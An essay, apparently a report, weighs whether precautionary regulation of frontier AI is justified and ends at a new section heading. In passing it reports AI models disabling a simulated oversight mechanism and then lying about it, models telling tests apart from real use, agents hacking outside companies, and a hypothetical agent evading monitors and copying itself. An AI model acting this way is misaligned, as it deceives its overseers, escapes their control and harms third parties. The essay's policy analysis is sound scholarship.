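# Whether caution in regulating AI is sensible, and whether commercial incentives undermine it

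## What counts as severe harm, caution and regulation

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. These models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about virology, and this range is the source of much of their value and much of the worry about them. Governments now have to decide what to require of these companies, while the people who know the technology best disagree about how dangerous it is.

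AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A 2023 survey asked them how probable it was that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so the choice of average changes the estimate by about a factor of three. With answers this far apart, a minister could find a qualified adviser to support almost any policy. The United Nations (2026), launching a scientific panel's first report on AI in July, described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty".

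Caution here means giving something up now to guard against a harm that nobody has shown to be likely. It differs from regulation. A company can hold back a model voluntarily, and a legislature can be cautious about passing a law it might struggle to repeal.

### The harms in question

Severe harm means harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage, or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definitions. Over 100 experts wrote this synthesis of research, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so its account of what models can do is already old, but its definitions have held up better.

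One kind of severe harm is a cyberattack. A criminal group might use a model to search an electricity grid's software for an unpatched flaw and write code to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages, from choosing a target to keeping access to its network. AI could take over stages that used to need scarce human skill, which would let more people attack more targets. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

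Biological weapons raise a similar worry about skill. A model might tell someone with little training why a virus culture keeps dying, which normally takes years of laboratory work to learn. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Even with good answers, an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and manual skill. It is hard to establish how much a model would help, because testing this directly would risk breaking national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers mostly use harmless substitutes. In 2025, several developers had no proof that their models were dangerous but released them with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

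Loss of control is stranger. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. An example would be an agent that manages a company's cloud servers, pursues a goal its owners never intended, hides this from the monitoring software and copies itself elsewhere before anyone can shut it down. For that to happen, three conditions would have to hold together:

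- the system has the abilities needed to undermine control;
- it has a tendency to use them that way;
- somebody has deployed it where it has the access to do damage.

Parts of this scenario have occurred in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Some experts think the full scenario is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

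Large economic damage could follow from any of these, or from an ordinary fault. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere. If many banks relied on one model to screen payments, a single defect could stop payments at all of them at once. Mass unemployment, which people sometimes include here, would happen gradually rather than in a single incident, and economists disagree about whether it will happen at all. It would also need different remedies, because testing a model before release may catch a defect but will do little for a translator who has lost work to AI.

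Definitions of catastrophic harm from AI differ widely. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, set it at 100 people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale where "catastrophic" began at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage of a comparable order, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. This threshold is 20,000 times higher than California's current one for people and 100 times higher for dollars. An accident that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but count only as "substantial"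 on the experts' scale.

The financial and human thresholds within each definition do not match either. The ratio in California's law is $20 million of damage to each person killed or badly hurt, while on the experts' scale it is $100,000 to each death. A risk can therefore reach "catastrophic" on the experts' scale far more easily through financial loss than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different sorts of harm in mind. Two people who each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may mean very different harms.

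These severe harms are distinct from the harm that AI already does. Saeri and colleagues list discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud as the familiar kinds. Criminals clone a relative's voice to persuade someone to send money, and in larger cases company executives have authorised transfers of millions. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Such harms are smaller per incident but can still be serious for the victim. Because fraud comes in thousands of separate cases, police, courts and legislators can watch what happens and adjust, though even here reliable statistics are scarce. The first engineered pandemic might do severe harm before governments had any earlier case to learn from.

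AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening at a modest scale and could become severe, so the line between severe and lesser harms does not neatly separate the future from the present. Even so, evidence of one kind of harm is weak evidence of the other. A legislator can learn almost nothing about loss of control from a documented case of a biased hiring tool, and doubts about human extinction are no reason to ignore voice-cloning fraud.

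### Uncertainty and the two errors

The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction in 1921 that fits this problem well. Under risk, in Knight's sense, people know the probabilities. A car insurer cannot say which drivers will crash next year, but it can work out from decades of claims roughly how many will. Under uncertainty nobody has such a figure, or several people have different ones and no record of past cases can show who is right. (In ordinary speech, and in most writing on AI, "risk" covers both.)

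Severe AI harm falls on the uncertain side because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. The pace of AI progress is also uncertain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up scenarios that range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD found too little evidence to rule out any of them.

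Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. Someone who puts that chance at zero will think the whole $1 billion is wasted, while someone who puts it at 70% will expect the rule to return seventy times its cost. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and they can't settle the disagreement as an insurer would, by consulting records. Real cases are harder still, because nobody knows very well what the rule would cost or how much of the danger it would remove.

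A government in this position can err by restricting a technology that would have been safe (needless restriction) or by permitting one that does serious damage (missed harm). Needless restriction is harder to see, because nobody investigates the loss of a drug that a laboratory would have discovered with a tool it was not allowed to use. Missed harm has identifiable victims and dates once it occurs, but until then the decision to permit the technology looks exactly like a sensible decision to leave an industry alone.

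Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 adds that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to use. Neither document gives a way to weigh one error against the other. The precautionary principle is one attempt to do so. It is a family of rules under which scientific doubt is not a sufficient reason to delay protection against serious harm.

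A badly designed rule can restrict useful work and still fail to prevent harm. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because the same ability to find software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them first. A broad ban on that ability would hamper law-abiding defenders, while attackers could turn to a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are already public. Developers cannot recall such a model.

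### From disclosure to prohibition

"Regulation" covers a wide range of measures, and much of the disagreement about whether AI needs it comes from people having different measures in mind.

Disclosure is the mildest form of regulation. The developer has to publish how it identifies severe risks and what it does about them, but nobody gains the power to stop a release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, most without being legally required to. California has since required the largest developers to publish them, a group that the think tank Brookings estimates at about five to eight companies.

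A duty to report incidents goes a little further. The developer must tell the authorities when a system has failed or somebody has misused it in a way that could cause harm, even if the developer would rather keep the incident quiet. The weakness of this duty is that the report comes after the event.

In an independent audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the published plan is good and whether the company follows it. Few auditors understand frontier models well enough to do this. The earlier version of California's bill delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to give the profession time to grow.

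Requiring approval before release is a bigger step than the milder measures, which let a company release its model unless someone finds a reason to object. Under an approval system, the company must wait until a regulator agrees, so the burden of proof shifts to the company. Something like this has already happened informally. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", to leave time for assessments of what it could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). But an approval system can be no better than its tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the tests may miss dangerous abilities.

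Limits on pace, or pacing, would slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Approval applies to a finished model, but pacing would apply earlier, during research and training, where a regulator would have to decide what to measure and how fast is too fast.

The strictest form of regulation is a ban, usually on a particular kind of system rather than on all AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a ban on AI far beyond human ability. According to the paper, this would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, which is much more than a disclosure law requires.

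Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it occurs, sits to one side of this range and can accompany any part of it.

The ordering is rough, because how many developers a rule covers can matter as much as how strict it is. A yearly audit of every start-up might cost more in total than an approval process for five giants. Still, the measures differ enough that an argument about one seldom applies to the next. The low cost of publishing a safety plan is a decent argument for requiring disclosure, but not for licensing. Similarly, showing that the evidence is too thin to justify a ban doesn't weaken the case for incident reports, which are partly meant to supply that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws lessons from the history of the internet, consumer products and energy, accepts that policy must often be made under uncertainty and favours transparency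 and third-party auditing, a position consistent with opposing a pause.

*Deciding how to respond* (2025) describes policymakers as deciding first whether to act and then which instrument to use. But whether acting is wise depends on the action. A 1% chance of disaster might easily justify requiring people to fill in a form without justifying a halt to research.

### Two questions to keep apart

Whether caution is justified depends on how likely and how bad the harms are, how much protection a given rule would provide, and what burdens it would impose. A separate question is whether company money weakens rules that the public needs or shapes them to suit the largest firms. Some companies may support strict rules to burden their rivals, and others may oppose them only to protect their profits, but neither motive settles whether the rules are wise.

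In one respect, profit does bear on whether caution is sensible. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the developer, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If so, developers will tend to spend too little on safety, which is a reason for rules regardless of who lobbies for or against them.

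An argument's funding does not determine whether it is true. A senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Anthropic sells frontier AI and has a stake in how governments regulate it, so the statement comes from an interested party, as does any rival's assurance that the danger is slight. Such interests are a reason to check the claims, but they cannot replace checking. They matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim because the company has not published the test results behind it, whether those results are alarming or reassuring.

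## The case for regulating before the risk is certain

The case for regulating AI early does not require anyone to show that a disaster is likely. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Severe harm from AI would be very large and perhaps irreversible.
2. The danger is credible, though nobody can put a reliable number on it.
3. Certainty may come only with the harm itself.
4. Some protective measures are affordable.
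5. So governments should take some measures now.

The size of the harm separates frontier AI from ordinary products, where a government can let mistakes happen and learn from them. If a new kettle catches fire, the manufacturer recalls it and improves the design. The harm must also be credible, or the argument would justify defences against any disaster that somebody can imagine, such as an alien invasion. The case for acting now depends on proof arriving late, because a government that expected a clear warning in good time could accept the other premises and still wait. If precautions are affordable, the argument supports actual rules rather than just a general wish for safety, but only rules that cost little for the protection they give.

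The worry that proof of a danger will come too late is older than the debate over AI. In the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science of global warming was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop rejected calls to wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. That reasoning fits a system escaping human control, which might leave no second chance to control it, better than it fits cyberattacks. Those vary in scale, so a government may well see a damaging one before it sees a severe one.

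The argument also requires that the protective measures not create dangers as bad as the one they guard against. The list leaves out this premise, and much of the philosophical dispute about precaution concerns it.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of frustration with regulators who had waited too long. Asbestos is a standard example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time scientists had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

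The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is not to be a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It does not require any particular measure, and a government can turn down an expensive one on the grounds that it is not cost-effective.

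The strong form of the precautionary principle appears in a statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity, and not on the public. For AI, this would mean that OpenAI or Google had to prove a model safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues favour shifting the burden because they think developers ought to understand the threat from their products before selling them. They cite a judge's reasoning in a case about nuclear tests that whoever is causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. That is a good reason to make developers run the tests and hand over the results. But nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model will never help a terrorist or evade its overseers, so requiring literal proof would come close to a ban.

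Critics of the weak form complain that it is trivial. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that no sensible person demands absolute proof before taking precautions, so everybody already complies with the weak form and it has no force. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that it restricts how governments may decide without making the decision for them. It rules out any method that leaves them unable to act whenever the science is unsettled, such as a cost-benefit test that cannot begin without a numerical probability.

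The debate about AI supports Steel on this point. One critic of AI regulation, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, argues that rules aimed at existential threats should wait until regulators know more. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that a California bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Both treat uncertainty as a reason to hold back, which the weak form denies it is. The weak form's real limitation is that a government could accept it and still never take a precaution, because it leaves every other objection to a rule, such as its expense, in place.

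### When every option carries a danger

Sunstein's objection to the strong form is more damaging. He takes the strong form to demand that governments regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. But regulation can endanger people too. Suppose a regulator withholds a model because it might help someone engineer a pathogen. The same model might have helped a laboratory find a treatment for the next pandemic, so withholding it also puts people's health at risk. The strong form, as Sunstein reads it, therefore forbids both releasing the model and withholding it.

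Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. Most formulations apply only to serious threats, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historical case studies in which the dangers of regulating and of not regulating were far from equal. A minimum standard of evidence would exclude remote possibilities, but Steel shows why this is not enough. If the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard, the principle still recommends both for and against it. In the pathogen example, the lost treatment may be just as plausible as the engineered disease.

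Another proposed fix is to consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is being cautious about infection, even though overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this as well, because there is no good reason to ignore a serious side effect when making the decision.

Steel's own remedy is a pair of tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution passes the consistency test if the standard of evidence and harm that justifies it does not also count against it. The efficiency test selects the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. An incident-reporting duty for AI developers easily passes the consistency test, because nobody has given a plausible account of how filing reports could cause mass deaths. A halt to frontier development in one country is harder to defend. Critics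 may argue that it would let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. If a plausible but unproven danger is enough to justify the halt, this danger is enough to count against it. Sunstein's objection therefore weakens the case for sweeping measures far more than the case for modest ones.

The decision theorist Martin Peterson went further in 2006, offering a formal proof that any serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. A simple example of such a conflict is a ministry that always prefers the policy with the lower chance of catastrophe. It would have to give up nearly every medical benefit of AI to reduce that chance by one in a trillion. Most people think a large enough gain can make up for a small enough increase in danger, which the ministry's rule never allows.

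The usual reply to Peterson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that the proof assumes too much knowledge. It requires decision-makers to list every outcome, rank them all, and say at least which are more likely. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that writers generally do not apply the principle where precise quantitative predictions are possible. The reply works well for loss of control, because nobody can list the outcomes, but less well for cyberattacks, where a regulator can often tell which of two attacks is more likely and would be foolish to ignore the difference.

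### A version for catastrophes only

Sunstein's and Peterson's objections don't apply to the weak form, because it doesn't specify which option a government should choose. The version limited to catastrophes does, through a rule called maximin, under which the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. Suppose that one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the option that pays 7 or 6, because its worst result is one point better, and it does so even if the unlucky result has only a 1% chance of happening. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is sensible only under four conditions:

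- nobody has reliable likelihoods for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees;
- the options that caution rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The requirement of realism serves the same purpose as credibility in the five-step argument. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue, another writer on climate ethics, calls the realism requirement the "anti-paranoia requirement".

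AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Estimates ranging from 0% to 70% suggest that nobody has reliable likelihoods, and human extinction is unacceptable on almost any view. Whether the threat is realistic is disputed, because parts of a loss of control have occurred in laboratories but some experts still find the full scenario implausible. Whether AI meets the condition about gains depends on the regulation. Society loses little if a company has to publish a safety plan, but a halt to frontier development might deprive patients of new treatments, which they would not consider a minor loss.

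Another difficulty with maximin is that it can recommend against a precaution because the precaution might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for reasons that scientists dispute. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might not work, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. If the treatment fails, both happen, for a total of −17. The worst result of leaving the lake alone is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing.

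Minimax regret, another cautious rule, gives the opposite answer. It measures how far each result falls short of the best achievable in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose worst shortfall, or regret, is smallest. The worst regret from treating the lake is 5, when the treatment proves unnecessary or useless. The worst regret from leaving it alone is 7, when treatment would have saved it, so the rule picks treatment.

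AI regulation resembles the iron acetate. If a costly regulation might fail to prevent a catastrophe, its worst outcome is the catastrophe plus the cost of the regulation, so maximin, strictly applied, counts against adopting it. Maximin favors the regulation only if it reliably prevents the catastrophe. In Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution assures that people will avoid the catastrophe at minimal cost. No measure for frontier AI offers that assurance. Steel adds that where these conditions hold, the decision is easy and many other decision rules would agree with maximin, so the principle gives little help with harder decisions.

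Climate policy faces the same problem. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, accept that the danger is grave but think this style of argument has reached a dead end. Rawls could design a thought experiment with one decision-maker and two well-defined options, but a real government's protective measures may drive polluting industries to countries with laxer policies, provoke voters into electing a government that abandons climate policy, or carry catastrophic risks of their own. Regulating AI raises similar difficulties, since companies can move and rival governments can go ahead with development.

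The catastrophe version thus avoids the charge of incoherence by covering only the simplest cases. Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts this version within limits. Druzin and colleagues point out that he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and thinks a large margin of safety makes sense when a danger is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. He would therefore not object to all precaution against severe AI harm, though he would want regulators to choose the least costly means.

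Regulators can also be cautious without looking only at the worst case. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, while still counting the good ones. The ordinary method multiplies each benefit by its probability. Buchak allows a cautious person to multiply it by something smaller, such as the square of the probability. Under the ordinary method, it is worth giving up 1% of the value of the future to remove a 1% chance of losing all of it. A society that squares the 99% chance of a good outcome gives that outcome a weight of about 98%, so it should be willing to give up almost 2%.

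Buchak argues for this kind of caution when a government acts for people whose attitudes to risk it does not know, including future generations. Unlike maximin, this approach considers the downsides of precautions. But it requires probabilities, and it is doubtful whether anyone has them for the gravest AI harms.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who restricts the open release of AI models must therefore be able to explain the reason to the people who lose by it. If the reason is a forecast, the forecaster must be able to justify it, and they argue that each known way of justifying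 a forecast fails for human extinction by AI.

The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class, as a car insurer does. For human extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

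A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin global agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is purely physical. An AI catastrophe would depend on technical progress and on how governments and companies behaved, and no accepted theory covers those.

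That leaves judgement, and a forecaster's good track record may not be enough reason to trust it here. Skill at predicting elections need not carry over to extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record can hide a large error about rare events. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, this forecaster overstates it ten-thousandfold. Yet the 1% minimum changes the answer for only about one event in a hundred, and even then it barely affects the score. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the better forecaster's average advantage is roughly one ten-thousandth of a point, and it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish that from luck. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take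 about a trillion.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also push estimates up, because the logarithmic rule penalizes without limit anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

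This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 10% like an insurer's calculation, but a weaker one against early regulation, because the five-step argument does not use a figure. It needs the danger to be credible, and a danger can be credible even when nobody can measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also does not cover all severe harms. Past cyberattacks and disease outbreaks are imperfect guides to AI-assisted ones, but they are much better guides than animal extinctions are to superintelligence.

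They do support some action, favouring policies that fit a range of estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the existential risk were negligible. But they reject restricting AI development, which they say is likely to increase existential risk. That prediction has no reference class or track record behind it either, so it fits poorly with the rest of the essay. Their defence is that anyone who wants to limit freedom has to justify it, while the other side does not. The Wingspread statement puts the burden on the developer instead, and much of the disagreement is about who should bear that burden when neither side can prove its case.

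### The reply from Lawfare

Matthew Tokson, a law professor, answered them on the website Lawfare. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines a regulatory agency whose scientists report a substantial risk that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot quantify the risk with any precision, but most researchers in the field believe the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. Tokson asks whether the agency should regulate it or do nothing because the risk is uncertain.

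Almost anyone would say that the agency may act. This establishes the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that the lack of a precise number is not enough to rule out regulation. Governments have accepted this principle before, and Tokson cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples, while granting that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

The example proves less than it seems to, because it takes for granted much of what people dispute about AI. In the example, scientists mostly agree that the technology is dangerous. Tokson says the same of AI, citing a survey in which a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. But the median answer to the question that Kauk reanalysed was 5%, so at least half of the researchers gave that figure or a lower one. The example also leaves out the technology's possible benefits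 and the effects of the agency's rule. Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the lost benefits outweighed the harm it prevented. The case for regulation then depends on the benefits and drawbacks of particular rules, which the example doesn't help to assess.

Tokson also recommends maximin, and argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. As the dying lake example shows, this does not follow from maximin alone, because a rule that makes a catastrophe less likely but still possible leaves the worst case unchanged. Reducing the chance is still a good reason for a rule, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the chance falls, and judging that requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

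Tokson also replies that experts can estimate the risk by dividing it into parts. They can ask how likely it is that someone will build AI more capable than humans, that such a system will not share human goals, and that it will then wipe people out. Each part has precedents. AI has surpassed people at chess and Go. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it instead, because that was quicker. Invasive species have driven native ones to extinction. Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability for the whole.

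Dividing the question this way shows where people disagree but does not make the answer reliable. If reasonable estimates of each of the three parts range from 10% to 90%, the product ranges from 0.1% to about 73%. The comparison with invasive species is also close to the one with animal extinctions that Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected.

Some parts of the case have better evidence now than in 2024. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure environments, so the claim that AI can do dangerous things its developers did not want no longer depends on arguments from chess. This makes the danger more credible, especially for cyberattacks, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

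The two sides are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Both could support better defences for hospital computers, which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. They disagree about measures whose main benefit is protection against catastrophe. Tokson supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a justification for such measures that does not rest on a guessed probability.

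### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because of the danger of human extinction. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. They also base it on the right to life, which binds states under human rights treaties and customary law. This right forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats by others, so it could oblige a government to regulate private companies that have no direct human rights duties.

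The right to life is the better-supported half of the argument. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if no death results. In a 2022 decision on a complaint against Australia, it considered harm from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, so a threat need not be imminent. States may also be responsible for harm that starts on their territory and kills people abroad, which would matter for any country that hosts a frontier AI company.

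The article's weakest step is extending the precautionary principle from the environment to AI, and its own footnotes contain evidence against this. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. A legal scholar cited in the article argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach when writing about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. *The Precautionary Principle*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, describes the Rio wording as widely recognised by states but finds no uniform understanding of the principle.

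Some court rulings support Druzin and colleagues. A European Union court has extended the principle to health and consumer safety, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. But waste sites and reservoirs are familiar hazards, and engineers know how they fail. In a case about police protection, the same court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A court that took that approach to AI would have trouble finding a breach, because experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

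Winning the legal argument would also leave open what kind of regulation governments must adopt. States have some freedom to choose how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation to later work. A government that required developers to publish safety plans could plausibly claim to have done its duty.

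## The case for waiting for evidence and regulating uses

Most serious opponents of early rules on frontier AI still support regulating how AI is used. They would, for example, keep hospitals answerable to health regulators whether a doctor or a program makes the diagnosis. They object to rules that bind AI developers or restrict models before anyone has shown what harm a model does.

Four independent arguments support this position. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does harm when people put it to use, which leaves time to build defences. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that rules written in advance cannot stop harms nobody foresaw. David Sacks, who co-chairs Donald Trump's council of science and technology advisers, would rely on lawsuits. The Trump administration has treated AI as a race that a cautious country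 might lose to China.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that it will change the economy over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

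They expect slow change because after researchers invent a better AI method, somebody has to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Electric generators did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because most of the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

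Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own checks, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

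Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the benefits and dangers of AI both arise mainly when people deploy it. On this view, the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than what banks, hospitals and police forces let the models do, and regulators in each field can limit that.

Criminals won't seek a regulator's approval, so misuse needs a separate argument. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the recipients will be customers or fraud victims. Allowing such requests may help fraudsters, but refusing them would also block honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences that act later in the attack, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment.

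They call this approach resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its source. It includes some rules for developers, such as transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help whatever course AI takes. They reject nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on publishing model weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so such controls would have to become steadily harsher. Relying on a few models would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows.

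In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. Nuclear controls could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck.

A head start of a few months may still be useful. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, a hospital that gets the model in March can fix many of them before attackers have an equivalent in June. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time.

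A bigger problem for resilience is that somebody has to fund and organise it. It depends on Congress, several federal agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far. They want the government to get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but a legislator voting this year has to compare a licensing rule with the resilience the country is likely to get, which may be far less than it needs.

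Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user) as a "speculative" risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. If misaligned AI is like the asteroid, research might show that the true danger is zero, so research should come first.

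The asteroid comparison favors waiting because astronomers had seven years, and watching the asteroid couldn't bring it closer. But companies are building more capable AI systems while research on misalignment continues, and those systems may arrive before researchers have an answer. Anyone who has to decide without that answer has no reason to take a 2% chance like the asteroid's less seriously than a 2% chance of war.

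### How the view has fared in 2026

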